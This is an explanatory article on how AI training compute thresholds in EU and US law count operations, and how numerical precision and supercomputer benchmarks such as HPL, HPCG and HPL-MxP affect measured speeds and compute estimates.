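# How benchmark choice and numerical precision affect compute thresholds for AI training

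## Operations, speeds and the laws that count them

A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as an amount of arithmetic. To train an AI model, a developer runs a large body of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This takes an enormous number of operations (additions and multiplications). Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government and three US states have adopted rules that use the number of operations to determine which models they regulate. Other rules apply to hardware, based on how many operations a chip or a cluster of chips can perform per second.

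A company's legal duties depend partly on whether its model's training compute exceeds a threshold. A provider above the EU's upper threshold must evaluate the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A developer above California's threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model, and if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million it must also publish and follow a safety framework. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, lists reasons to use compute for thresholds: it is objective, a developer can estimate it before training, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Those reasons hold only if two people who honestly count the compute in the same training run get the same number.

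### Totals and speeds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers. FLOP here always means a count of operations, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares a training run's compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

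Total operations equal speed multiplied by time. On a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, a figure from US Executive Order 14110, a run of 10^26 operations lasts 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. A run of 10^25 lasts about 28 hours, and one of 10^23 about 17 minutes. Real clusters do not sustain their theoretical peak, the speed calculated from their specifications. At 40 per cent of peak, the 10^26 run takes 29 days, though the number of operations is the same.

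Legal commentary often confuses "FLOPs", a plural, with "FLOPS", which usually means operations per second. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's article for the law firm Fenwick, gives the executive order's limit for clusters as "10^20 FLOPs", omitting "per second". The law firm Pinsent Masons describes FLOPS as a measure of computing power, then uses the same unit for the EU's limit on total operations. This confusion can badly mislead readers, because a single chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s completes 10^20 operations in 28 hours, but a cluster needs 100,000 such chips to reach 10^20 operations per second.

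### How computers store numbers

Floating-point form is scientific notation in binary. The computer divides the bits of a number into three fields: one bit for the sign, several for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest for the fraction, which sets its digits. For ordinary values,

value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the bias is a fixed offset that lets a stored exponent, always zero or more, stand for negative powers as well. The number 6.5, for example, is 1.625 × 2², or 1.101 × 2² with the first factor in binary. The 16-bit format BF16, whose bias is 127, holds it as sign 0, exponent 129 and fraction 1010000. The leading 1 takes up no bit, because every ordinary value has it.

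More exponent bits give a format a wider range of numbers, and more fraction bits make the steps between neighbouring numbers smaller. In this field, "precision" means the total number of bits. The table lists the common formats and the value each one stores for π.

| Format | Bits | Sign / exponent / fraction | Largest value | π becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 1 / 11 / 52 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 3.141592653589793 |
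| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1415927 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 3.0 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 3.0 |
| INT8 | 8 | whole number, no exponent | 127 | 3 |

Unlike the other formats, INT8 holds only whole numbers, from −128 to 127. Software multiplies them by a separate scale factor to cover other ranges. INT8 arithmetic uses integer operations, which affects how the wording of the laws below applies to it.

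A chip can perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, partly because the circuits are smaller. To multiply two floating-point numbers, it multiplies every bit of one fraction by every bit of the other, counting the leading 1 as part of each fraction. That takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products in FP64, 576 in FP32, 64 in BF16 and 16 in the E4M3 version of FP8. A designer can therefore fit many more low-precision multipliers in the same area of silicon. An FP8 number also takes up one byte of memory, compared with eight for FP64, so the same memory connection delivers eight times as many numbers per second. Advertised speed rises by less than the number of one-bit products falls, because a chip must also handle exponents, add up results and move data. Chip makers often quote about twice the speed for half the bits.

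Scientific simulations often need FP64 because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision. Developers commonly multiply in BF16 or FP8 and add up the products in FP32, so a single training run contains operations at several precisions.

### Matrix multiplication and the multiply-add

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a large neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. It computes each output by multiplying every input by a separate weight (a kind of parameter) and adding the products. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs therefore has about 16.8 million weights, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) it performs about 16.8 million multiplications and as many additions. In general, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m × k × n multiplications and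 as many additions. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the model's error, mainly through two more matrix products per layer.

Since every multiplication comes with an addition, chips have an instruction called a fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c in one step and rounds once at the end. Chip makers' advertised speeds and researchers' estimates of training compute normally count it as two operations. The layer in the example therefore performs about 33.6 million FLOP per token.

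A multiply-add is conventionally counted as two operations, so counting it as one instruction halves the reported total. A training run of 8 × 10^24 multiply-adds uses 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP under the convention, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Counted as instructions, the same run totals 8 × 10^24 and falls below the threshold. An engineer would call the second figure a mistake, but none of the statutory definitions discussed below explicitly rules it out.

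### The limits in law

The first threshold to take effect came from Executive Order 14110, which the White House issued in October 2023. Section 4.2(b) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. Both are training thresholds, set on the total number of operations used to train a model. The same section set a capacity threshold, based on speed, for clusters in a single data centre, linked by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. These figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as he confirmed to Congress in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

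The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as posing systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, altered other parts of it in July 2026, but the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and marks no amendment to the article. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

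The EU uses a lower figure to help determine whether a model is general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure as the compute typical of a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, after proposing a different value in its public consultation. A model can exceed the figure without being general-purpose, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

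In the United States, state laws now set the compute thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. The first version of New York's RAISE Act instead referred to "computational operations" and added a test of more than $100 million in computing costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost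 word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. The act takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but large developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks.

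The table covers the EU and the United States, with the position in early October 2026.

| Rule | Wording of the limit | Kind of operation | Precision named? | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | "measured in floating point operations is greater than 10^25" | Floating-point | No | In force since August 2024; duties for these models apply from 2 August 2025 |
| EU Commission guidelines, paragraph 17 | "training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP" | Floating-point | No | Issued 18 July 2025; indicative and non-binding |
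| California, SB 53 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Integer or floating-point | No | Approved 29 September 2025; in force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Integer or floating-point | No | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Integer or floating-point | No | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
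| US Executive Order 14110, models | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations"; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Integer or floating-point | No | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | "10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second" | Integer or floating-point | No | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |

Several online copies of these texts lose the superscript, so 10^26 appears as "1026". New York's bill prints it as "10º26".

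The American wording is broader than the European because it includes integer operations. A run that did all its multiplications in INT8 would count in full under the state laws but hardly at all under a literal reading of Article 51. Developers mostly train in floating-point formats, so the difference matters little at present, but it would matter more if integer training became common. Commentators tend to overlook it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, for example, gives the threshold in all three states as 10^26 "floating-point operations" without mentioning integer operations.

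The European wording is broader in one respect, because it counts assignments as well as mathematical operations. The AI Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value in a variable. Programs do this constantly, and engineers do not count it as arithmetic. A provider who applied the definition literally would have to add an uncertain and possibly large number of assignments to the total. The Commission's guidelines have an annex on estimating training compute, but the definition itself is in the Act.

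None of the rules in the table specifies a numerical precision. The natural reading of a training threshold is that every operation counts as one, whether it multiplies two 64-bit numbers or two 4-bit ones. The omission is a bigger problem for a capacity threshold, because the same cluster has a different theoretical maximum for each format its chips support, and the executive order did not specify which to use. US export controls do account for precision, by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation.

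The thresholds also differ in how strictly they determine which models are covered. In the EU, crossing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls cumulative training compute "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's capabilities. In the three states, the number is part of the definition, so a foundation model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do. But the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition.

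According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, "there is no agreed-upon standard" for measuring training compute. This doesn't matter to a developer whose total is a thousand times below a threshold, but when the total is within a factor of two, counting a multiply-add as one operation or two can decide whether the run crosses it. The owner of a cluster faces a similar choice when a chip's data sheet lists several speeds. In both cases, the question is whether the run or machine falls on the same side of the threshold under every reasonable way of counting.

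## Dense and sparse benchmarks, and why they rank machines differently

The owner of a machine can check the speed on its data sheet by timing a test program, but the result depends on the program. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, reaches 2,198 × 10^15 FLOP/s on High Performance Linpack (HPL) but 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the speed, on High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG). Both tests use 64-bit numbers and count operations correctly. HPL works on a dense matrix, which has few zeros, while HPCG works on a sparse matrix, which consists almost entirely of zeros.

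HPL scores determine the order of the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since 1993. The organisers also publish HPCG scores for the machines that have them. They mostly state speeds in petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s), or 10^15 operations per second. An exaFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s, and a teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a thousandth of a PFLOP/s.

### How HPL works

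HPL solves n equations in n unknowns, written Ax = b, where A is an n × n table of coefficients. The program fills the table with random 64-bit numbers, according to Netlib's *HPL*, a page of the online library that distributes the software. It then uses the method that schools teach for two equations. Given 4x + 5y = 13 and 2x + y = 5, subtracting half the first equation from the second leaves −1.5y = −1.5, so y = 1 and x = 2. For larger systems, Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* calls the method LU factorisation with partial pivoting:

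1. Find the largest entry in the first column and swap its row to the top. Dividing by a very small number would magnify rounding errors, and the swap avoids this.
2. Subtract a multiple of the top row from every row below it, so that the first unknown disappears from those rows. Keep the multipliers.
3. Do the same with the next column and the remaining rows, until the coefficients form a triangle, called U. The multipliers form another triangle, called L, and L × U equals A with its rows reordered.
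4. Solve the two triangular systems, each of which yields one unknown at a time.

The operation count follows from step 2. When m rows remain below the top one, the program updates m × m entries, each with one multiplication and one subtraction, which makes 2m² operations. Adding these up for m from n − 1 down to 1 gives about (2/3)n³. The triangular systems add only about 2n², so

HPL speed ≈ (2/3)n³ ÷ time.

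The numerator comes from this formula, not from a count of the operations the chips performed, so any extra operations a program performs don't increase it.

Whoever runs the test chooses n. For LineShine it was 37,647,359, according to the data file that Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) publish with the list, so the run counts as 3.56 × 10^22 operations. At the reported speed it took about four and a half hours. El Capitan, an American machine in second place, used n = 24,768,000, which gives 1.01 × 10^22 operations in about 93 minutes. LineShine's run therefore had 3.5 times as many operations as El Capitan's, although the machines' speeds differ by only about 20 per cent. It had about a third of the 10^23 operations in the European Commission's criterion for general-purpose models.

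A chip can perform many operations on each number it fetches from a dense matrix. The matrix has n² entries and the solution takes (2/3)n³ operations, which is (2/3)n operations per entry, or about 25 million for LineShine. HPL also groups the columns into blocks, so most of the work is matrix multiplication, as it is in neural network training.

### How HPCG works

HPCG imitates a simulation of heat spreading through a solid. It divides the solid into a three-dimensional grid, and the equation for each point involves that point and its 26 neighbours in the surrounding 3 × 3 × 3 cube. Each equation forms a row of a matrix, with 27 non-zero entries, or fewer at the surface of the solid. *HPCG Technical Specification* (Heroux, Dongarra and Luszczek, 2013) gives the example of a grid of 280 × 320 × 540 points, which produces 48,384,000 equations and 1,298,936,872 non-zero entries. Only about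 one entry in 1.8 million is non-zero. The program stores each non-zero value with its column number. At 12 bytes per entry this takes about 16 gigabytes, whereas the full matrix would take nearly 19 million gigabytes.

Elimination would turn many of the zeros into other numbers and destroy this advantage. HPCG instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it in repeated rounds, each with three main parts.

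- A preconditioner computes a rough correction to the guess. It uses a Gauss-Seidel sweep, which goes through the equations in order and solves each for its own unknown, using the newest values of the neighbours. A second sweep goes through them in reverse. The multigrid part of the preconditioner repeats this on coarser grids, where errors that stretch across many points shrink faster.
- A sparse matrix-vector product multiplies the matrix by the direction in which the method is about to change the guess.
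- Dot products and vector updates work out how far to move in that direction and then change the guess.

In the 2013 specification, the sweeps and the matrix-vector product account for about 93 per cent of the arithmetic. For a row with 27 entries, the product takes 27 multiplications and 27 additions, or 54 operations, and a forward and a backward sweep together take about 108. The three dot products and three vector updates add only 12. This specification did not include multigrid, which adds further sweeps.

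Gauss-Seidel is hard to spread across millions of cores, because an unknown can't be updated until the neighbours that come before it have their new values. HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS* describes the Gauss-Seidel sweep as a test of how well a processor handles such delays.

HPCG stops after a fixed number of iterations, whether or not it has found the solution. The score is the number of operations in those iterations divided by the time (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2019, *High Performance Conjugate Gradient Benchmark (HPCG)*). The time includes 1/500 of the time spent setting up the problem. An official run must last at least 30 minutes.

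The rules prevent testers from making the problem easier. The matrix is symmetric and its pattern is regular, but Heroux and colleagues do not allow a program to exploit either fact, or to use fewer than 64 bits in any phase. Testers may reorder the equations so that more cores can work at once. If the method then needs more rounds to make the same progress, the extra operations earn no credit, as with HPL.

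### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. For each row of the sparse product, the chip reads 27 values of 8 bytes and 27 column numbers of 4 bytes, or 324 bytes in total. It also reads and writes about 16 bytes of vector data, provided that each vector value stays in cache for the roughly 25 times it is used. The row's 54 operations therefore require about 340 bytes, an intensity of 0.16 FLOP per byte.

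Dense multiplication has a much higher intensity. Multiplying two b × b blocks and adding the result to a third takes 2b³ operations. The chip reads three blocks and writes one, which at 8 bytes per number is 32b² bytes. The intensity is b ÷ 16, so it grows with block size and reaches 62.5 FLOP per byte at b = 1,000. Robert Schreiber made this argument for block methods in 1988, in a passage that opens a chapter of *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms, Second Edition*. He argued that blocks hold b² elements but support work of order b³, so a machine can compute much faster than it moves data.

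The roofline formula turns an intensity into an upper limit on speed:

attainable speed = min(theoretical peak, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit on speed rises in a straight line until it reaches the peak, then stays flat. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists a 64-bit peak of 60.3 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second for LineShine's processor, the LX2. The table applies the formula to one LX2.

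| | Sparse matrix-vector product | Dense multiplication, b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 54 per row | 2 × 10^9 per block |
| Bytes moved | about 340 per row | 3.2 × 10^7 per block |
| Arithmetic intensity | 0.16 FLOP per byte | 62.5 FLOP per byte |
| Bandwidth × intensity | 0.64 TFLOP/s | 250 TFLOP/s |
| Theoretical peak | 60.3 TFLOP/s | 60.3 TFLOP/s |
| Attainable speed | 0.64 TFLOP/s, 1.1% of peak | 60.3 TFLOP/s, 100% of peak |

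The memory and arithmetic limits meet at 60.3 ÷ 4, or about 15 FLOP per byte. Below that intensity, doubling the LX2's memory bandwidth would double its speed, while adding arithmetic units would not make it any faster. Above it, the reverse holds. Dense blocks as small as about 240 × 240 numbers reach the arithmetic limit.

The measured results fit this well. LineShine has 45,360 of these processors, so its limit on the sparse product is about 29 PFLOP/s, and it scores 22 PFLOP/s on HPCG. The roofline ignores the network between processors and the waiting in the Gauss-Seidel sweeps, which probably explain most of the gap. On HPL the machine reaches about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak, even though the fast memory next to the processors can hold only about 1.5 million gigabytes of the roughly 11.3 million in the HPL matrix. Each number takes part in so many operations that the processors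 can fetch the rest from slow memory in time.

### How the two tests rank the same machines

The table below lists the ten fastest machines on HPCG in June 2026, ordered by HPL rank. The scores come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), and the last column gives the ratio between each machine's HPCG and HPL scores.

| Machine | Main chip | HPL rank | HPL, PFLOP/s | HPCG rank | HPCG, PFLOP/s | HPCG as share of HPL |
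|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | LX2 | 1 | 2,198 | 1 | 22.00 | 1.00% |
| El Capitan, US | AMD MI300A | 2 | 1,809 | 2 | 17.41 | 0.96% |
| Frontier, US | AMD MI250X | 3 | 1,353 | 4 | 14.05 | 1.04% |
| Aurora, US | Intel GPU Max | 4 | 1,012 | 6 | 5.61 | 0.55% |
| HPC7, Italy | AMD MI300A | 6 | 571.5 | 5 | 5.95 | 1.04% |
| Fugaku, Japan | Fujitsu A64FX | 9 | 442 | 3 | 16.00 | 3.62% |
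| Alps, Switzerland | Nvidia GH200 | 10 | 434.9 | 9 | 3.67 | 0.84% |
| LUMI, Finland | AMD MI250X | 11 | 379.7 | 7 | 4.59 | 1.21% |
| Leonardo, Italy | Nvidia A100 | 12 | 241.2 | 10 | 3.11 | 1.29% |
| CHIE-4, Japan | Nvidia B200 | 21 | 135.4 | 8 | 3.76 | 2.78% |

Fugaku ranks ninth on HPL, the dense benchmark, but third on HPCG, the sparse one. Frontier is three times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but slower on HPCG. Aurora is likewise nearly 1.8 times as fast as HPC7 on HPL but slower on HPCG. CHIE-4 scores just above Alps on HPCG, despite having less than a third of its HPL score.

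Ranking by theoretical peak gives yet another order. El Capitan has a higher peak than LineShine, 2,821 PFLOP/s against 2,736, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), but it achieves only 64 per cent of that peak on HPL.

The HPCG ranking omits machines without a submitted result, including JUPITER Booster, the German machine in fifth place on HPL. JUPITER Booster uses the same GH200 chip as Alps. If it also had the same ratio of HPCG to HPL performance, it would score about 8.4 PFLOP/s on HPCG and replace HPC7 in fifth place.

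TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the ten leading HPL systems had not changed since June and that LineShine still led both the HPL and HPCG rankings. South Korea's new Hanggang ranked twelfth on HPL with 342.6 PFLOP/s and eighth on HPCG with 4.29 PFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026).

Machines with the same chip tend to have similar ratios, whatever their size. El Capitan and HPC7, both built on the MI300A, have ratios within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. Other factors also matter, since Alps and Hanggang both use the GH200 but have ratios of 0.84 and 1.25 per cent.

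Fugaku's ratio is far higher because it has a lot of memory bandwidth for its arithmetic speed. Each of its 158,976 nodes has one processor with a peak of only 3.4 TFLOP/s. All 32 gigabytes of a node's memory are the fast type placed right beside the processor, compared with only about a ninth of LineShine's memory. The HPCG score is equivalent to about 0.1 TFLOP/s per node, which at 0.16 FLOP per byte requires roughly 0.6 terabytes per second from the node's memory. At peak speed, Fugaku therefore performs at most about 5 operations for each byte its memory can deliver, compared with 15 for the LX2. LineShine has about five times Fugaku's theoretical peak but scores less than 40 per cent higher on HPCG.

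This design kept Fugaku near the top of the HPCG ranking as it fell down the TOP500. Fugaku led the TOP500 from June 2020 to November 2021, according to Science Japan. It also took first place on HPCG in 2020 and stayed there until El Capitan overtook it, according to HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG Performance List announced at SC25* (2025).

### Why HPCG exists, and why HPL remains

Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500, was one of HPL's critics. Dongarra and Heroux (2013), in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, wrote that a machine's HPL rank had been a good guide to its rank on real applications in the early 1990s, but that the link had weakened by 2013. Many scientific programs solve differential equations, which requires high bandwidth and fast access to data scattered around the memory, and HPL doesn't test either properly.

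Their example was Titan, an American machine that led the list in November 2012. Each of its 18,688 nodes had a conventional processor and a graphics chip. During the HPL run, the graphics chips held all the data and did all the floating-point work, whereas a scientific program newly moved to Titan would typically run on the conventional processors and hand over only selected parts to the graphics chips.

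Dongarra and Heroux worried even more about the effect on design. Manufacturers build machines to do well on the benchmark people watch, and a machine built for HPL might include expensive parts that real programs could not use. The two warned that the quickest way to reach an exaFLOP/s on HPL could be a design that was very unattractive for their own applications. A better benchmark would rank machines by how well they run real applications, and any change that improved the score would also improve performance on those applications.

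Results since then support the warning only in part. Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that led the list in 2017, fits it, scoring 93 PFLOP/s on HPL but only 0.371 PFLOP/s on HPCG, a ratio of 0.4 per cent. However, five machines have now passed an exaFLOP/s on HPL, and three of them rank first, second and fourth on HPCG because they are large enough to make up for their low ratios.

Some applications run at speeds close to the HPCG figure. Dongarra describes a simulation of 86 billion brain cells on LineShine that reached 24.44 PFLOP/s on 18,432 nodes. That is about 1.1 per cent of those nodes' 64-bit peak, while LineShine's HPCG score is 0.8 per cent of the whole machine's peak. A runtime estimate based on the HPL score would have been many times too short.

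Dongarra and Heroux wanted to keep HPL, which they valued as a record of historical trends, a stress test for new machines and a figure that people outside the field can understand. HPL is also better for comparison, because every machine on the list has an HPL score, while only 129 had an HPCG score in November 2025. HPL is still the more relevant test for dense workloads, because an HPCG score depends mostly on memory bandwidth and is a poor measure of how fast a machine can multiply dense matrices. HPCG Benchmark also describes HPL as representative of some important applications.

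### Graph500, a test with almost no floating-point work

HPL and HPCG both report results in FLOP/s, but Graph500 ranks machines on a task for which FLOP/s has almost no meaning. The machine receives a graph, a huge set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges), like people and friendships in a social network. In the breadth-first search test, it starts from one vertex, finds all its neighbours, then all their unvisited neighbours, and so on until it has reached every vertex it can. The score is the number of edges it follows per second.

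NVIDIA reports that a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 chips took first place on the Graph500 list in November 2025, at 410 trillion edges per second. The graph it searched had 2.2 trillion vertices and 35 trillion edges, so a full search at that speed takes less than a tenth of a second. Fugaku led an earlier list at about 204 trillion edges per second, using 152,064 nodes.

A search of this kind puts a heavy load on memory and the network, because the next vertex can be stored anywhere in the machine. The processors mostly read and compare vertex numbers and mark the vertices they have visited. This involves hardly any floating-point arithmetic, so the FLOP count would be close to zero even if the search used thousands of advanced chips.

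FLOP is therefore a poor general measure of computing effort. It suits training thresholds because training is mostly matrix multiplication. The EU counts only floating-point operations, so its count would exclude much of the work of a training method that relied on searching and looking things up. The American state laws also count integer operations, but they do not specify whether these include comparing two vertex numbers or calculating a memory address.

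### What a benchmark changes

Training's arithmetic intensity is much closer to HPL's than to HPCG's. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes 4,096 tokens at once in BF16 performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations and moves about 100 megabytes of weights, inputs and outputs. That is roughly 1,400 FLOP per byte, far above the level at which memory limits the speed of an LX2, so HPCG's ratio of about 1 per cent does not indicate how fast such a layer runs.

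HPL is only a rough guide to AI training performance, because it uses 64-bit numbers and developers train at 16 bits or fewer. LineShine ranks first on the TOP500, which uses HPL, but fourth on HPL-MxP, a dense test that allows lower precision. Experts told Reuters that the TOP500 result does not make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI work (The Express Tribune, June 2026). Most of the largest AI clusters are not on the list.

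Benchmark choice has a narrow effect on compute thresholds because it changes the measured speed of a machine but not the number of operations in a given training run. The model, the data and the training method determine that number. A run of 10^25 operations would take 53 days at LineShine's HPL speed and more than 14 years at its HPCG speed.

The benchmark can still distort an estimate of the total. Suppose a regulator knows only that a developer trained a model on all of LineShine for 60 days. Multiplying the time by the HPL speed gives 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Multiplying by the HPCG speed gives 1.1 × 10^23, about a hundredth as many. To get the right total, the regulator would need the speed at which the developer's program actually ran.

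## Low-precision benchmarks and advertised peak speeds

HPL-MxP, the low-precision counterpart of HPL, gives much higher speeds. El Capitan, for example, reaches 1.8 exaFLOP/s on HPL and 16.7 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP. The speeds on data sheets vary even more, with NVIDIA listing from 34 to 3,958 TFLOP/s for a single chip, the H100. Because developers train models at low precision, these figures look more relevant to AI than an HPL score, but each depends on a convention about which operations to count.

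### How HPL-MxP works

HPL-MxP solves the same kind of dense system as HPL, Ax = b, and demands an answer of the same accuracy. It saves time by doing most of the work at low precision and correcting the errors afterwards. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe the procedure:

1. Fill the matrix with random numbers, adjusted so that elimination stays accurate without swapping rows. The program may rescale them to fit the narrow range of a low-precision format.
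2. Factorise the matrix into the triangles L and U at low precision, with 16-bit floating point as the minimum. A common arrangement multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32 bits.
3. Solve the two triangular systems to get a rough answer.
4. Work out in 64-bit arithmetic how far the rough answer misses b, and use L and U to turn that miss into a correction. Repeat until the answer is accurate enough.
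5. Apply HPL's own accuracy test. A run that fails it, or needs more than 50 rounds of correction, is invalid.

Solving 7x = 22 with a crude value for 1/7, such as 0.14, shows why step 4 works. The crude value has the same role as L and U in HPL-MxP. The first answer is 22 × 0.14 = 3.08. Seven times 3.08 is 21.56, which is 0.44 short of 22. Multiplying this shortfall by 0.14 gives a correction of 0.0616 and a new answer of 3.1416. Another round gives 3.142832, and the true value is 3.142857. Each round makes the error 50 times smaller, even though the value used for 1/7 stays at 0.14.

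The benchmark recommends a more robust version of this loop called GMRES (generalised minimal residual method). Simple refinement can stall when small changes in the matrix greatly change the answer. GMRES stores the directions of its earlier corrections and combines them to make the remaining mismatch in the equations as small as possible.

Each round of refinement takes roughly 4n² operations, half to multiply by A and half to solve with L and U. Even 50 rounds on a matrix with n = 10 million would add only about 0.003 per cent to the (2/3)n³ operations of the factorisation. Refinement can take a larger share of the running time, because the whole machine has to synchronise in each round.

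### What the score measures

The score uses almost the same formula as HPL:

HPL-MxP score = ((2/3)n³ + (3/2)n²) ÷ total time

The operation count in the numerator depends only on n. If El Capitan ran both tests at the size it used for HPL, each run would be credited with 1.01 × 10^22 operations. The HPL run took about 93 minutes, and HPL-MxP, at 16.7 exaFLOP/s, would take about 10 minutes. The ratio of the two scores therefore measures how many times faster the machine reaches an equally accurate answer to a problem of the same size.

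The score is not a full count of the operations the chips executed, because it excludes those added by scaling and refinement. Most of the operations it does count are 16-bit. Dongarra and Luszczek caution that the results "are not the traditional flop/s", since the type of operation changes from stage to stage.

*HPL-MxP*, a critical note on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, points out that a program could roughly double its score by factorising in FP8 instead of FP16, while solving the same problem to the same accuracy. According to the note, the organisers began to require at least 16 bits after FP8 entries appeared around November 2025. Dongarra and Luszczek had already published that minimum in September, so it is unclear whether the entries or the rule came first. An earlier copy of the rules on the benchmark's website, HPL-AI, sets no minimum.

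According to the note, HPL-MxP's matrices are also easier than HPL's because they don't require row swaps. The processors therefore have less to communicate, so part of the speed-up comes from the easier problem rather than from low precision.

### LineShine in fourth place

The table shows the top four machines on HPL-MxP in June 2026, along with CHIE-4, which had the largest speed-up on the list. The scores come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), except for CHIE-4's HPL-MxP score, which is its HPL score multiplied by its speed-up.

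| Machine | Main chip | HPL, exaFLOP/s | HPL-MxP, exaFLOP/s | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | Intel GPU Max | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | LX2 | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| CHIE-4 | Nvidia B200 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

The three American machines were already in the first three places in November 2025, when JUPITER was fourth, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

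TOP500 attributes LineShine's small gain to its design, which uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), with no separate low-precision accelerators. A processor that doubles its speed each time the number of bits halves would run four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, which is close to LineShine's gain of 3.6. The other machines gain far more because they have circuits built for low-precision matrix multiplication.

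A large speed-up can also reflect weak 64-bit performance. CHIE-4's B200 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, are very fast at 16 bits but slower at 64-bit matrix arithmetic than the previous generation, Hopper. Dongarra and Luszczek attribute this decline to designing for fewer bits.

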